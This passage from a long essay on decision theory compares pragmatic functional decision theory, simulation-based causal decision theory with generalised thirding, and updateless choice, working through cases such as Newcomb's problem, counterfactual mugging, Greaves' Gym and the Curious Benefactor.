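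Better starting beliefs could overcome these limits. The agent could begin with a high probability for the arrow whenever she sees evidence that would persuade a person that a predictor is accurate, or with mathematical beliefs about which algorithms are alike. *ACDT* says that with "the correct priors" the agent comes close to various other acausal theories. But anyone who could write down the correct priors about similar algorithms would already have solved much of FDT's problem, and the agent's learning would add little in a situation she meets only once.

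### Searching for a match

Pragmatic FDT (p-FDT), which dates from 2026, starts from what people already know about comparing algorithms. It responds to critics who say that FDT has no precise meaning. One of them is the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who argues, as *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* reports, that nobody can ever give a proper definition of what would follow if a function had a different output. The author of p-FDT makes no attempt at one. A p-FDT agent proceeds as follows:

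1. She works out which act CDT recommends and what its expected utility is. This is her baseline.
2. She searches for parts of the world that probably match her own decision process.
3. For each candidate, she looks for the best rule connecting her inputs to her outputs, on the assumption that her choice of rule also sets the rule followed by the matching process. She weights this by the probability that the match is real. With the remaining probability, the world behaves as CDT assumes.
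4. If the best rule for some candidate beats the baseline, she calls that match exploitable. She adopts the exploitable rule with the highest expected utility, and if there is none, she does what CDT recommends.

In p-FDT, two processes match if they are isomorphic, meaning that a relabelling turns one into the other. Let f be the agent's function, g the other process and φ the relabelling, which pairs each input of f with an input of g and each output of f with an output of g. The two are isomorphic if g = φ ∘ f ∘ φ⁻¹. That is, translating any input of g into the agent's terms, applying f and translating the result back gives g's output for that input.

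The match can be partial. Two thermostats with different circuitry match in the relevant respect if both switch the heating on below the set temperature. An agent playing against a copy of herself only needs to know that they will both cooperate or both defect.

### How likely does the link have to be?

Suppose that an agent in Newcomb's problem gives probability p to there being a perfect link between her decision and the prediction. If there is no link, the opaque box is full with probability q whatever she does. Scoring both options under both hypotheses gives:

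- One box: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × (q × $1,000,000 + $1,000)

One-boxing is ahead by p × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so it wins whenever p is above 0.001. The value of q makes no difference.

But p-FDT's last step compares one-boxing with the plain CDT value of two-boxing, which is q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. That figure ignores the possibility of a link. One-boxing now wins by p × (1 − q) × $1,000,000 − $1,000, so p has to exceed 0.001/(1 − q):

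| Credence that the box is full (q) | One-boxing has to have p above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 |
| 0.999 or more | no value is high enough |

The two thresholds agree only when the agent is sure that the box is empty. The bottom row shows a serious problem. Someone who has taken one box many times and found a million will be very confident that the box is full this time. Under the rule as stated, she then takes both boxes even if she is certain of the link, and a predictor who simulates her will foresee this and leave the box empty.

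The Adversarial Offer exposes the same flaw. CDT values one of the seller's boxes at $0.50 or more. A buyer who is certain that the seller's prediction depends on his decision process can do no better than decline, which is worth $0. Because that is less than $0.50, the match is not exploitable, so he falls back on CDT and buys a box. The p-FDT paper cites this same case as proof that CDT agents lose money.

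An easy repair is to score CDT's act under both hypotheses, like every other option. The one-boxing threshold is then 0.001 for every q, and the buyer keeps his money. The baseline becomes redundant, since an agent who finds no plausible match sets p near zero and reaches CDT's answer anyway. The repaired theory is FDT's calculation, averaged over the agent's uncertainty about which arrows to draw. With a threshold as low as 0.001, the agent's choice depends almost entirely on what counts as evidence for a link.

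### When do two systems run the same algorithm?

The philosopher Will MacAskill doubts that there is any fact for such evidence to be about. His paper *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* argues against the idea that two physical systems can objectively run the same algorithm.

MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that is identical to an ordinary one except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out each sum and then reverses its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If a minus sign marks a positive number in the foreign country, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. He thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which description is correct. Whether a simulating predictor runs the agent's algorithm would then also be a matter of interpretation,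 and FDT would recommend one-boxing on one interpretation and two-boxing on another.

On most accounts of physical computation, a process runs an algorithm if its states can be mapped onto the algorithm's states. Many such mappings usually exist, which makes this problem worse. MacAskill suggests that some part of the US economy might happen to match FDT's algorithm. An agent who supposed that her output was different would then also have to suppose that the economy was different.

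On p-FDT the calculators match, because the relabelling leaves the inputs unchanged and only adds or removes a minus sign from the output. This is a good answer for the calculators. The agent needs to know which display goes with which of her outputs, and both interpretations agree on that, so she doesn't need to know what the sign "really" means. The same is true of a predictor who simulates her perfectly but always writes down the opposite of what the simulation does. An agent who knew this would take both boxes to be predicted to take one.

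The p-FDT reply to the economy example is weaker. It is that nobody has proposed a plausible match between a person's brain and the US economy, or a reason to expect one, and that an agent could not exploit a match she did not understand. This keeps strange matches out of her calculations only because she cannot find them. MacAskill's objection was that such a match would be irrelevant to her choice even if she knew about it.

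p-FDT finds matches with methods that programmers and scientists already use. The easiest cases are exact copies, faithful simulations, and the same code running on two machines. Programs that do the same job in different ways also count as matching if their outputs agree, though CDT+E's test would miss them. If the agent can't see inside a process, she can test it on many inputs, looking for one where its output differs from hers. If someone claims to be a predictor, she can check their track record and run randomized trials to see whether the predictions follow people's decision processes or merely something correlated with them.

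### From genes to simulations

MacAskill also argues that most predictors don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. If Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, a predictor need only know where someone comes from. Another predictor might paint the transparent box green because he knows the agent can hardly resist that color. FDT would presumably treat these as mere correlations and recommend two-boxing. MacAskill objects that the intuition for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked, so FDT loses much of its motivation.

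He then argues that FDT's recommendations change arbitrarily. Suppose that some physical condition, like the smoking lesion, both inclines people to one-box and directly causes money to be in the opaque box. FDT recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that another agent checks for the condition and fills the box if they find it. FDT's supporters would presumably call this a prediction and recommend one-boxing, though it is hard to see why the agent's involvement should matter. There is also a long series of cases between a lesion and a sophisticated predictor, each slightly more complicated than the last, and somewhere in the series a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation.

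The author of p-FDT accepts that the recommendation switches, and adds that it can do so more than once:

| How the predictor works | Is there an exploitable match? | p-FDT's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for a gene that correlates 99.9% with two-boxing | No, since the gene does not vary with the decision | both boxes |
| Goes by nationality | No, for the same reason | both boxes |
| Is a perceptive human with a good gut sense | A limited one | usually both boxes |
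| Simulates the agent | Yes | one box |
| Simulates an agent who can tell when she is in the simulation | Yes | one box if simulated, both if real |

On this account, it makes no difference whether an agent is involved in filling the box. An agent who looks for a lesion and fills the box accordingly is responding to the lesion, and would make the same prediction if the decision-maker had deliberated differently. So p-FDT recommends two-boxing in both versions of MacAskill's case, and the first of his jumps disappears. p-FDT also gives a definite answer about predictions made from a gene, which Barnett found hard to classify.

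An example involving nationality shows how strictly the rule applies. Suppose that Scots one-box because they follow something like FDT, and that the predictor knows only that Scots in general one-box. A Scot who changed her mind would still be Scottish, so the prediction would stay the same. She should therefore take both boxes, and she will probably find the opaque one full. According to the p-FDT proposal, a Scot who one-boxes here credits the predictor with more insight than he has. If every Scot took both boxes for this reason, a predictor who kept records would notice, but no individual's choice would affect those records much.

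The verdict on the perceptive human does not fit p-FDT's own arithmetic. If she reads the agent's decision process well enough to be right 60% of the time, one-boxing is worth $600,000 and two-boxing $401,000. One-boxing is also worth well over the plain CDT baseline, which is $501,000 when q is 0.5. Two-boxing would be right only if she were instead reading something correlated with the decision, such as nervousness or general temperament. Human judges probably read both, so an agent facing one would have to estimate how much of the judge's success comes from each.

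Estimating in this way also makes MacAskill's other jump less abrupt. As a series of predictors grows more sophisticated, the agent's confidence in a link can rise gradually, and the value of one-boxing rises with it. Her choice still flips, but only when the two options are worth about the same to her, as in any decision tipped by a small change in probability. This helps only while she is uncertain. If she knew every physical detail of the predictor, she would still have to decide whether it matched her closely enough, and a sharp cutoff would bring the jump back. p-FDT could avoid this only if matches came in degrees, so that a crude model of the agent varied partly with her choice.

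### Does pragmatic FDT define FDT or replace it?

The tests in p-FDT help find FDT's logical arrows. p-FDT deals with counterpossibles by stipulating that once the agent has found a match, she treats her choice as setting both processes at once. If her function in fact outputs "one box", the claim that a simulation of her would have chosen both boxes if she had is still a counterpossible. Testing her function and the simulation on many inputs shows that their actual outputs agree, but it doesn't show what either would do if her function gave a different answer here.

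The p-FDT paper argues that this is harmless, because fixed rules stop the agent from reasoning her way to a contradiction, much as CDT's do operator stops her from asking what would have caused her to act differently. But the paper concedes that p-FDT fails against a predictor who rewards the agent for choosing the option she ranks second, and that an agent who assumed she could find every match that exists might still run into contradictions.

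p-FDT is therefore incomplete as a definition of FDT. It also differs from FDT as a decision procedure, because two agents can both follow p-FDT correctly and still choose differently if one is better at finding matches. An agent who overlooks a copy of herself has followed p-FDT correctly, but she has the wrong graph according to FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares present it.

The tests also give conflicting answers about twins who have the same program by coincidence. Comparing the programs shows a perfect match, so the agent should cooperate. But changing one twin's rules would not change the other's, so the kind of randomized trial p-FDT recommends for predictors would count the match as a superficial correlation, like the gene. A causal theorist can accept every link that passes the randomized trial, because those are ordinary causal links. To accept the link between coincidental twins, she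 would have to trust a comparison of programs over the result of an experiment, and p-FDT contains no argument for doing so.

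## Can the chance of being a simulation replace acausal influence?

A causal theorist who wants to take one box can also keep CDT's formula and its physical account of causation, but change the agent's beliefs about where she is. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem simulates the chooser so faithfully that the simulated chooser also seems to face two boxes. An agent who sees the boxes may then be the simulation. If she is, the predictor has not yet filled the opaque box, and her taking one box will cause the predictor to fill it.

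The causation here is physical and runs forwards in time, so the version of CDT in the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* includes neither backward causation nor subjunctive dependence. It does need self-locating beliefs, which are beliefs about one's own place in the world. For example, someone can know the whole calendar and still be unsure what day it is.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out the result for a perfect predictor and an agent who gives credence one half to being the simulation:

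- If she is the simulation, taking one box fills the opaque box, so it is worth $1,000,000 more than taking both.
- If she is the real chooser, the contents are settled, and taking one box costs her $1,000.

One-boxing is therefore ahead by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, assuming she cares about what the real chooser receives even if she is the simulation. On that assumption, one-boxing wins whenever her credence in being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

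### How likely is it that she is the simulation?

The right credence is less obvious when the predictor is imperfect. Cooper and colleagues imagine a predictor who is right 75% of the time and starts by tossing a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor fills the opaque box with 50% probability. If it lands tails, the predictor simulates the agent and fills the box if and only if the simulation takes one box.

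The agent chooses once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. This matches the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once after heads and twice after tails, and cannot remember any earlier waking. Philosophers disagree about how likely she should think heads is when she wakes. "Halfers" say one half, because she was certain to wake at least once and has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say one third, because on average a third of her wakings follow heads. In Newcomb's problem, a halfer assigns a probability of 1/4 to being the simulation, and a thirder assigns 1/3.

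Both theories take one box when the prize is a million dollars, but they can disagree about smaller prizes. The table shows the advantage of one-boxing over two-boxing for the usual prize and for an opaque box that may hold only $2,500. The last row gives the difference in expected payoff as calculated before the problem begins.

| | Credence in being the simulation | Lead with $1,000,000 | Lead with $2,500 |
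|---|---|---|---|
| Halfer | 1/4 | $249,250 | −$125 |
| Thirder | 1/3 | $332,667 | $167 |
| Judged in advance | | $499,000 | $250 |

The thirder's figure is always the figure calculated in advance divided by 1.5, the average number of times the agent chooses. Dividing by a positive number doesn't change which option is best, so a CDT agent who is a thirder makes the choice that was best in advance. A CDT agent who is a halfer does not always make that choice.

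Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved a general version of this in 1997 for problems in which the agent may be any of several exact copies. The agent uses generalised thirding, a rule that sets her credence in being at a place s in proportion to E[#(s)], the average number of times she will be there. The policy that is best in advance is then always among those CDT endorses. CDT endorses a policy if it is ratifiable, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it sees nothing better to do. A policy may assign probabilities to acts, such as cooperating 88% of the time.

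### Twins who are not copies

Cooper and colleagues call things that vary with the agent's policy "dependants", and ask whether the method still works when these are not exact copies of her. A dependence function F gives the policy the agent expects a dependant to follow if she follows a given policy herself.

Their main example is a prisoner's dilemma between twin sisters, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that wipes her memory, and chooses on two separate awakenings. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times, in which case Dorothea gains 3. Dorothea chooses once, and loses 2 if she cooperates.

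In the first version, if Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each awakening with probability F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³. Dorothea can get the same function by supposing that Theodora runs three simulations of her on each awakening. With probability 5/6, Theodora does what most of them do, and otherwise she does the opposite. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so by generalised thirding Dorothea gives credence 6/7 to being a simulation.

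She works out the value of cooperating as follows:

1. As a simulation, her choice matters only if the other two simulations on that awakening disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p).
2. If they do, her cooperating raises the chance that Theodora cooperates on that awakening from 1/6 to 5/6.
3. This helps only if Theodora also cooperates on the other awakening, which has probability F(p). Cooperating as a simulation is therefore worth 3 × 2p(1 − p) × 2/3 × F(p) = 4p(1 − p)F(p).
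4. As the real Dorothea, she loses 2 by cooperating. Overall, cooperating is better than defecting by (6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2.

This is zero when p is about 0.36 or 0.88, so at those values she has no reason to change her policy. It is negative when she always defects (p = 0), so she has no reason to start cooperating. It is also negative when she always cooperates (p = 1), so she would rather defect. Judged in advance, a policy is worth 2(1 − p) + 3F(p)² to her.

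| Probability of cooperating | Value in advance | Does CDT endorse it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| about 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

CDT therefore endorses both the best policy and the worst, which is to cooperate with probability 0.36. Further deliberation would soon move Dorothea away from the worst policy, because cooperating looks better if her probability of cooperating is slightly above 0.36, and defecting looks better if it is slightly below. But if she starts below 0.36 and adjusts her policy in this way, she ends up always defecting, and CDT gives her no reason to switch to the better policy. She could choose the policy that was best in advance, but that would be updateless choice, and she would not need her self-locating beliefs to make it.

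### Generalised generalised thirding

A fixed number of simulations can reproduce a dependence function only if the function is a polynomial that can be written without negative coefficients. The second version of the example does not meet this condition. Dorothea takes medication that makes her choose at random with probability 0.2, so she actually cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. The probability that Theodora cooperates on both awakenings is the same, so her chance of cooperating on each is √(0.8p + 0.1), which is not a polynomial.

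Cooper and colleagues offer several ways round this. If the function is continuous, Dorothea can approximate it more closely by using more simulations. If it is differentiable, that is, has a definite slope everywhere, she can use simulations that match only its slope at the policy she expects to follow. Or she can use the slope directly, without imagining any simulations, a method they call generalised generalised thirding (GGT).

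GGT gives each dependant a weight ρ and, for each act a, a response τ(a). Let π be the policy the agent expects to follow, π′ any other policy and ε a small number. The weight and responses must satisfy:

F(π + ε(π′ − π)) = F(π) + ερ(Σₐ π′(a)τ(a) − F(π)) + o(ε)

The last term is negligible when ε is small. As the agent's policy moves towards always taking a, the dependant's policy moves towards τ(a) at ρ times the rate. The agent sets her credence in being at place s in proportion to ρ × E[#(s)], where ρ is the weight of the dependant who acts there. She also believes that if she is that dependant and chooses a, the dependant will act according to τ(a).

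In the medicated version, Dorothea can use a weight of 0.8 for herself and 2 for Theodora. Theodora chooses twice, so Dorothea gives credence 0.8/(0.8 + 2 × 2) = 1/6 to being herself and 5/6 to being Theodora. If she is Theodora, choosing to cooperate raises the chance of cooperation on both awakenings by 0.2, which gains 0.6. If she is Dorothea, she loses 2 by cooperating. The expected gain from cooperating is 5/6 × 0.6 − 1/6 × 2 = 1/6, whatever p is. CDT therefore endorses only the policy of always cooperating, which is also the best policy to choose in advance.

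The general theorem applies whenever every dependence function is differentiable. CDT with GGT beliefs endorses a policy π if and only if, for every act a:

∂E[u | π]/∂π(a) ≤ 0

Here u is the agent's utility, and the derivative is the rate at which her expected utility, calculated in advance, changes as she shifts from π towards always taking a. At the best policy, no such shift raises her expected utility, so CDT always endorses that policy. CDT can also endorse policies that are better only than nearby ones, or policies where the slope is zero, such as 0.36 in the first version.

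The theorem holds because of how GGT sets the credences. When the policy changes slightly, the change in expected utility, calculated in advance, is a sum over all the places where the agent might be. Each place contributes ρ × E[#(s)] multiplied by what the policy change would cause there. CDT adds up the same effects, weighted by credences proportional to ρ × E[#(s)], so the two sums differ only by a constant factor. In the medicated version, that factor is 0.8 + 2 × 2 = 4.8. Multiplying CDT's margin of 1/6 by 4.8 gives 0.8, the rate at which Dorothea's expected utility in advance, 0.8p + 2.1, rises with p.

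This makes the credences look as if they were chosen to get the right answer. They are not unique, since a larger weight works equally well if the responses change to match. With a weight of 4 for Theodora, Dorothea's credence in being herself falls from 1/6 to 1/11, and each choice she makes as Theodora has half the effect. The recommendation stays the same, but nothing about the sisters determines which credence is correct, whereas the number of simulations could if Theodora were really running them.

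### Cases that no self-locating beliefs can fix

Cooper and colleagues also prove a limit on this approach. In their example, a predictor has poisoned a bottle of wine if and only if it predicted that the agent would drink it with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1 to the agent, drinking poisoned wine −100, and abstaining 0. The best policy in advance is never to drink.

Suppose she expects to follow that policy. If she is the real agent, the wine is safe, and she would rather drink it. If she is somehow the predictor's model, her choice makes no difference, because nobody will drink the wine. As long as she gives any credence to being real, drinking looks better, so CDT does not endorse abstaining. The proof covers every theory of self-locating beliefs that gives some credence to being an exact copy of the agent, allows her choice to influence what that copy does,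 and gives no credence to situations that cannot arise. The predictor's response jumps as soon as p rises above zero, so the dependence function is not continuous and the GGT theorem does not apply. An FDT agent abstains because the wine is poisoned on the supposition that her function outputs "drink".

The Adversarial Offer causes similar trouble. In the paper's version, the seller simulates the buyer and puts $3 in the box the simulation does not take, or in a random box if it takes neither. If the buyer and the simulation can toss separate coins, the best policy is to buy a box at random. The buyer then makes $0.50 on average, and CDT endorses this policy. If they cannot randomize independently, the best policy is to buy nothing. But a buyer who expects to buy nothing will buy a box, because he thinks that each box has an even chance of holding $3 if he is real, and that his choice does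 not matter if he is the simulation.

Cooper and colleagues find that changing his expectations about his own choice does not help either, as long as he gives some credence to being real. The buyer in the original Adversarial Offer also cannot randomize unpredictably, so the chance of being a simulation does not solve CDT's most damaging case.

### Predictors that do not simulate

The most obvious objection is that a predictor may rely on notes, statistics or good judgment of character, so there would be no simulation that the agent could be. Cooper and colleagues reply that she should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway. They suggest, as one justification, that whether she might be a given entity should depend only on its behavior or function. She could then treat anything that will act exactly as she does as an exact copy of herself.

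This reply makes the argument much less appealing. A detailed simulation might have experiences like hers, so she can seriously wonder whether she is one, but it is much harder to make sense of her wondering whether she is a page of notes. Deciding which things function as she does also brings back FDT's problem of determining when two systems run the same algorithm.

The mathematics of GGT does not help to choose between correlations, because it takes the dependence function as given. Cooper and colleagues define the best policy in advance evidentially, by conditioning on the agent's following it, and leave open how the dependence arises. They accept that on this definition one-boxing is best even if the predictor relies on the agent's genes. In the smoking lesion problem, an agent could therefore count the lesion as a dependant whose state matches her policy. She might then give credence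 one half to being an arterial lesion, and refrain from smoking in order not to cause cancer. To avoid this absurdity, she needs a reason from outside GGT to exclude the lesion beforehand. The original argument excludes it because a lesion does not simulate anybody.

### Knowing which one you are

Even when the predictor does simulate the agent, she may be able to tell that she is real. Cooper and colleagues mention a twin prisoner's dilemma in which the twins wear differently colored shoes. The color doesn't affect how either twin reasons, so their choices may still match perfectly. But an agent who sees that her own shoes are red knows which twin she is, so CDT recommends defecting.

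They respond by leaving observations out of their main model. Their theories may give the agent some credence in being an entity that sees something she doesn't. This restores cooperation, but the agent in red shoes now has to treat herself as possibly the one in blue, which, taken literally, means doubting what she can plainly see.

A critic could also stipulate that the simulation is not conscious, so that a conscious agent can be sure she is real. If noticing her own consciousness affects her choice, a simulation that lacks it may not predict her well. If it does not affect her choice, the simulation can still be accurate. Like the twin in red shoes, she then knows which one she is, so she no longer has a causal reason to take one box.

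### Whose money counts?

The argument also depends on what the agent wants. Suppose she cares only about what happens to herself, whether she is real or simulated. A simulated chooser never receives the million, so if she is a simulation, she gains nothing by getting the box filled. If she is the real chooser, she still gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, so she takes both.

In Newcomb's problem, a little concern for the real chooser is enough to reverse this. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real chooser, one-boxing is the better choice as long as the simulation values a dollar for the real chooser at more than a tenth of a cent. The simulation may also have exactly the real agent's memories and attachments, and care about the person with that name and family rather than about whichever of the two is now thinking.

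The chance of being a simulation is harder to substitute for acausal influence in the twin prisoner's dilemma, because both twins receive real payoffs. Suppose an agent does not know which twin she is and wants the best payoff for whichever twin she is. Defecting gets her $1,000 more in either case, so her uncertainty gives her no reason to cooperate. She cooperates only if she cares about one particular twin's payoff, say the first twin's, whichever twin she is. Cooperating then costs the first twin $1,000 if she is the first twin, and gets the first twin $1,000,000 if she is the second.

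Cooper and colleagues build this assumption into their model, which gives the agent a single utility function wherever she might be. They describe Dorothea and Theodora as self-interested. Yet when Dorothea supposes that she is Theodora, she still chooses what is best for Dorothea, although Theodora would do better by defecting. That is a strange preference for someone who thinks she may be Theodora. It makes more sense if "being Theodora" is a way of tracking how Theodora's choice varies with Dorothea's, but then it is not an ordinary belief about who Dorothea is.

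### A different belief behind the same choice

Cooper and colleagues distinguish their simulation approach from FDT by what the agent can influence. In their approach, she influences either the prediction or the real choice, depending on whether she is the simulation or the real agent, whereas an FDT agent treats her choice as settling both. With a perfect predictor, the expected value of one-boxing under FDT is therefore $999,000 higher than that of two-boxing. For a CDT agent who gives credence one half to being the simulation, the difference is $499,500, half as much, because her act determines only the prediction or only the real choice.

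The CDT agent does not have to suppose that a function has an output it cannot have, because a simulation could physically have chosen differently. She also does not need logical arrows in her graph when the predictor really does simulate her. But she has to be unsure whether she is the person who will receive the money. FDT does not require that doubt. If the predictor reasons through an FDT agent's decision procedure on paper, she can be certain that she is the one standing in front of the boxes and still take only one box.

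## Should the agent choose as if it had not seen what it has seen?

An agent who is certain that she is the one standing in front of the boxes may also see what is in them. Telling her to choose a policy instead of an act then does not settle what she should do, because she could compare policies using either the probabilities she has now or those she had before she looked. The formula for policy-based CDT, E[U | do(Π = a)], allows either. Updateless choice means choosing the policy that was best before one's observations came in, and then following it.

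### Full boxes and a lost toss

In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The first box contains $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the second if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

Given what she sees, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 and taking one gets her $1,000,000. The comparison was different before she looked. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time about what people would do if they saw two full boxes, and that anyone who finds the second box empty takes the $1,000.

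- A policy of leaving the $1,000 when both boxes are full is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.
- A policy of taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed in 2009, is the case that separated the two versions of CDT+E. The predictor asks the agent for $100 if a fair coin lands tails, and gives her $10,000 if it lands heads and he predicted that she would pay on tails. The coin has landed tails, so paying now costs her $100 and gets her nothing. Yet if his predictions are perfect, a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 before the toss, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing.

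| Theory | Beliefs it uses | Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Counterfactual mugging, after tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | her present ones | both boxes | refuse |
| Policy-based CDT that updates on observations | her present ones | both boxes | refuse |
| Policy-based CDT, Barnett's version | those from before she looked | one box | pay |
| FDT | those from before she looked | one box | pay |

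EDT agrees with CDT in both cases, because an EDT agent also conditions on what she has seen. The second row shows that intervening on the policy instead of the act does not by itself change which act is recommended. If the agent holds fixed that the box is full, or that the coin landed tails, no policy can change that fact, so the best policy is the one that contains the best act.

FDT falls in the bottom row because an FDT agent does not condition on what she sees. Abram Demski, who considers himself a follower of FDT, supports this reading in the comments below *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He thinks FDT is meant to recommend the same acts as its forerunner, Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility according to her prior, the probabilities she started with.

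Yudkowsky and Soares write FDT as a choice between acts, but they say in a footnote that they would prefer agents to choose between whole policies, which specify an act for every possible observation. They add that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. Suppose two copies of an agent win a prize only if they pick different boxes, and one copy sees a red card while the other sees a blue one. If the copy with the red card chooses only what to do on red, and has no idea what her function outputs on blue, neither box looks better to her. If she instead chooses the whole policy "left on red, right on blue", the copies are certain to win, because the other copy runs the same program and settles on the same policy.

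### The case for leaving the thousand

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that most people think it is rational to take both transparent boxes, but reply that the problem is equivalent to Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem, where many people have the opposite intuition. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, CDT and EDT agents see nothing to gain by paying. In the desert, they already know they won't pay, so they can't honestly promise to, and the driver leaves them there. Survival is worth $1,000,000, so the payoffs match those of the transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the cases differently because of how the stories present them, or because refusing to pay the driver betrays someone who saved the agent's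 life.

They also give three direct arguments:

- CDT and EDT agents would both bind themselves to one-box if somebody warned them early enough. If it is rational to precommit to something, they say, it should also be rational to behave predictably as though one had.
- A rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off, but an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold.
- People who leave the $1,000 almost always find a full box, and people who would take it almost always find an empty one.

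An EDT agent who wears the blindfold faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, so she takes one box and expects $990,000, provided the predictor foresees the blindfold. Without it, she expects $11,000. But a CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold, so the argument from information does not apply to her in this case.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the other two arguments are persuasive because of the argument from utility, the familiar argument that one-boxers end up richer. Causal theorists usually reply that an agent who sees two full boxes already has the good fortune this argument promises, and they ask why she should leave $1,000 behind.

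### Greaves' Gym

Barnett doubts that the principle about precommitment holds in general. His counterexample, Greaves' Gym, builds on a suggestion by Hilary Greaves. A gym offers the agent a year's membership, worth $550 to her, for $600. Last year she could have filled in a form that would have entitled her to a $100 discount. She can't remember whether she did, and has credence p that she did.

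Filling in the form was a rational precommitment, because registering and then joining leaves her $50 ahead. But if she probably didn't register, it would be foolish to join as though she had. A CDT agent who assigns probability p to having registered values joining at p × $50 − (1 − p) × $50 = $(100p − 50), and joins only if p is at least one half.

The case seems to be a problem for any theory on which agents choose policies. The best policy is to register and then join, so an agent who follows it will join now, however unlikely it is that she registered. Barnett avoids this because his theory treats policies that agree about the present act as the same. That leaves two policies, joining and not joining, and the probability that she registered is p under both, so she chooses as a CDT agent would. If she also distinguished policies by whether they include registering, "register and join"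 would be worth $50, "join without registering" −$50, and not joining nothing. She would pick the first and join at any value of p.

Barnett argues that the problem itself requires the coarser division, which a critic might otherwise call ad hoc. If the agent is uncertain whether she registered, then registering is not part of the policy she is now choosing, because choosing a policy that included it would settle whether she had registered.

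The reply is sound but incomplete, because the agent in Newcomb's problem may also be uncertain beforehand what sort of agent she has been, and Barnett lets her choose that. A better explanation of the difference is that the gym gives the discount to people who filled in the form, without predicting what anyone will do, so the agent gains nothing by behaving as though she had filled it in. Yudkowsky and Soares's principle concerns agents who *predictably* behave as though they had precommitted, and it is plausible only when somebody rewards them for being predictable.

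### The Curious Benefactor

Barnett's main test is a version of counterfactual mugging called the Curious Benefactor. If a coin lands tails, a wealthy psychologist asks the agent for $5. If it lands heads, he gives her $1,000,000 if he predicts she would have paid on tails. Barnett recognizes that his theory allows two ways of modelling the case. If the agent holds fixed that the coin landed tails, she refuses. If she treats heads and tails as still equally likely, paying is worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $5 = $499,997.50, so she pays. He considers this extra modelling choice a disadvantage of his theory, since CDT and EDT don't require it.

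He settles it with the general rule that the agent should not condition on anything she observed between the time her policy node came into existence and the time she acts. She still uses her observations to look up what her policy tells her to do, but not to decide which policy is best. So she pays the psychologist, and in the transparent Newcomb problem she takes one box.

A swindler could exploit her by tossing a coin in private until it landed tails and then telling her the story. Barnett replies that this would be a different decision problem, in which his theory would have her refuse. But she may not know which problem she is in. If r is her prior credence that someone who tells this story is honest, the expected value of paying is r × $499,997.50 − (1 − r) × $5. This is positive if r is above about 1 in 100,000, so she will pay $5 to almost anyone who tells the story convincingly.

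It also seems irrational to let a choice depend on a possibility one knows to be false. Barnett accepts this drawback and admits he has no compelling argument for paying in the Curious Benefactor itself. He relies instead on Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent who sets aside her observation that she has reached the city still compares a policy of paying with one that would have left her in the desert, so she pays. Because she would pay, she can make the driver a promise he will believe. Barnett concludes that ignoring such observations is an advantage, because her life goes best if she makes the promise and keeps it.

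That argument doesn't extend to the coin. The hitchhiker is in the city partly because of her policy, whereas the agent's policy had no influence on how the coin landed. The agent could adopt a narrower rule and set aside only observations that her own policy helped bring about. She would then pay the driver and leave the $1,000 in the transparent box, but keep her $5 once she knew that the coin had landed tails. Promising and paying in the desert gives her a better life than any alternative, while paying the psychologist after tails makes the only life she has slightly worse. The narrower rule's drawback is that, before the toss, she would want to bind herself to pay and would need some device to do it.

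### Does updateless choice waste evidence?

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* uses a more everyday example to challenge Demski's claim that FDT does best by the agent's prior. Suppose someone's prior was that she would prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, but she has since tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that avocado is the better choice by her prior, but that she should obviously have hummus.

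Demski replies that MacAskill has compared the wrong things. A policy assigns an act to each state of information, and "eat whichever I turn out to like" is better, judged by the prior, than "eat avocado whatever I learn". In most situations, the policy that was best in advance prescribes the same act the agent would choose if she updated. The two acts differ when what she would do on seeing something affects other branches (other ways events could have gone), as it does when somebody predicts her response.

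The same reasoning applies to the gym. Suppose the agent can search her files, and will find a receipt if and only if she registered. Before she searches, a policy of joining only if she finds a receipt is worth $50p, while joining regardless is worth $(100p − 50), which is less unless p is 1. An updateless agent therefore looks for the receipt and acts on what she finds. Barnett can say the same, because his description of the decision problem includes what the agent has observed, so a policy can assign different acts to finding a receipt and not finding one.

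### Starting from no evidence at all

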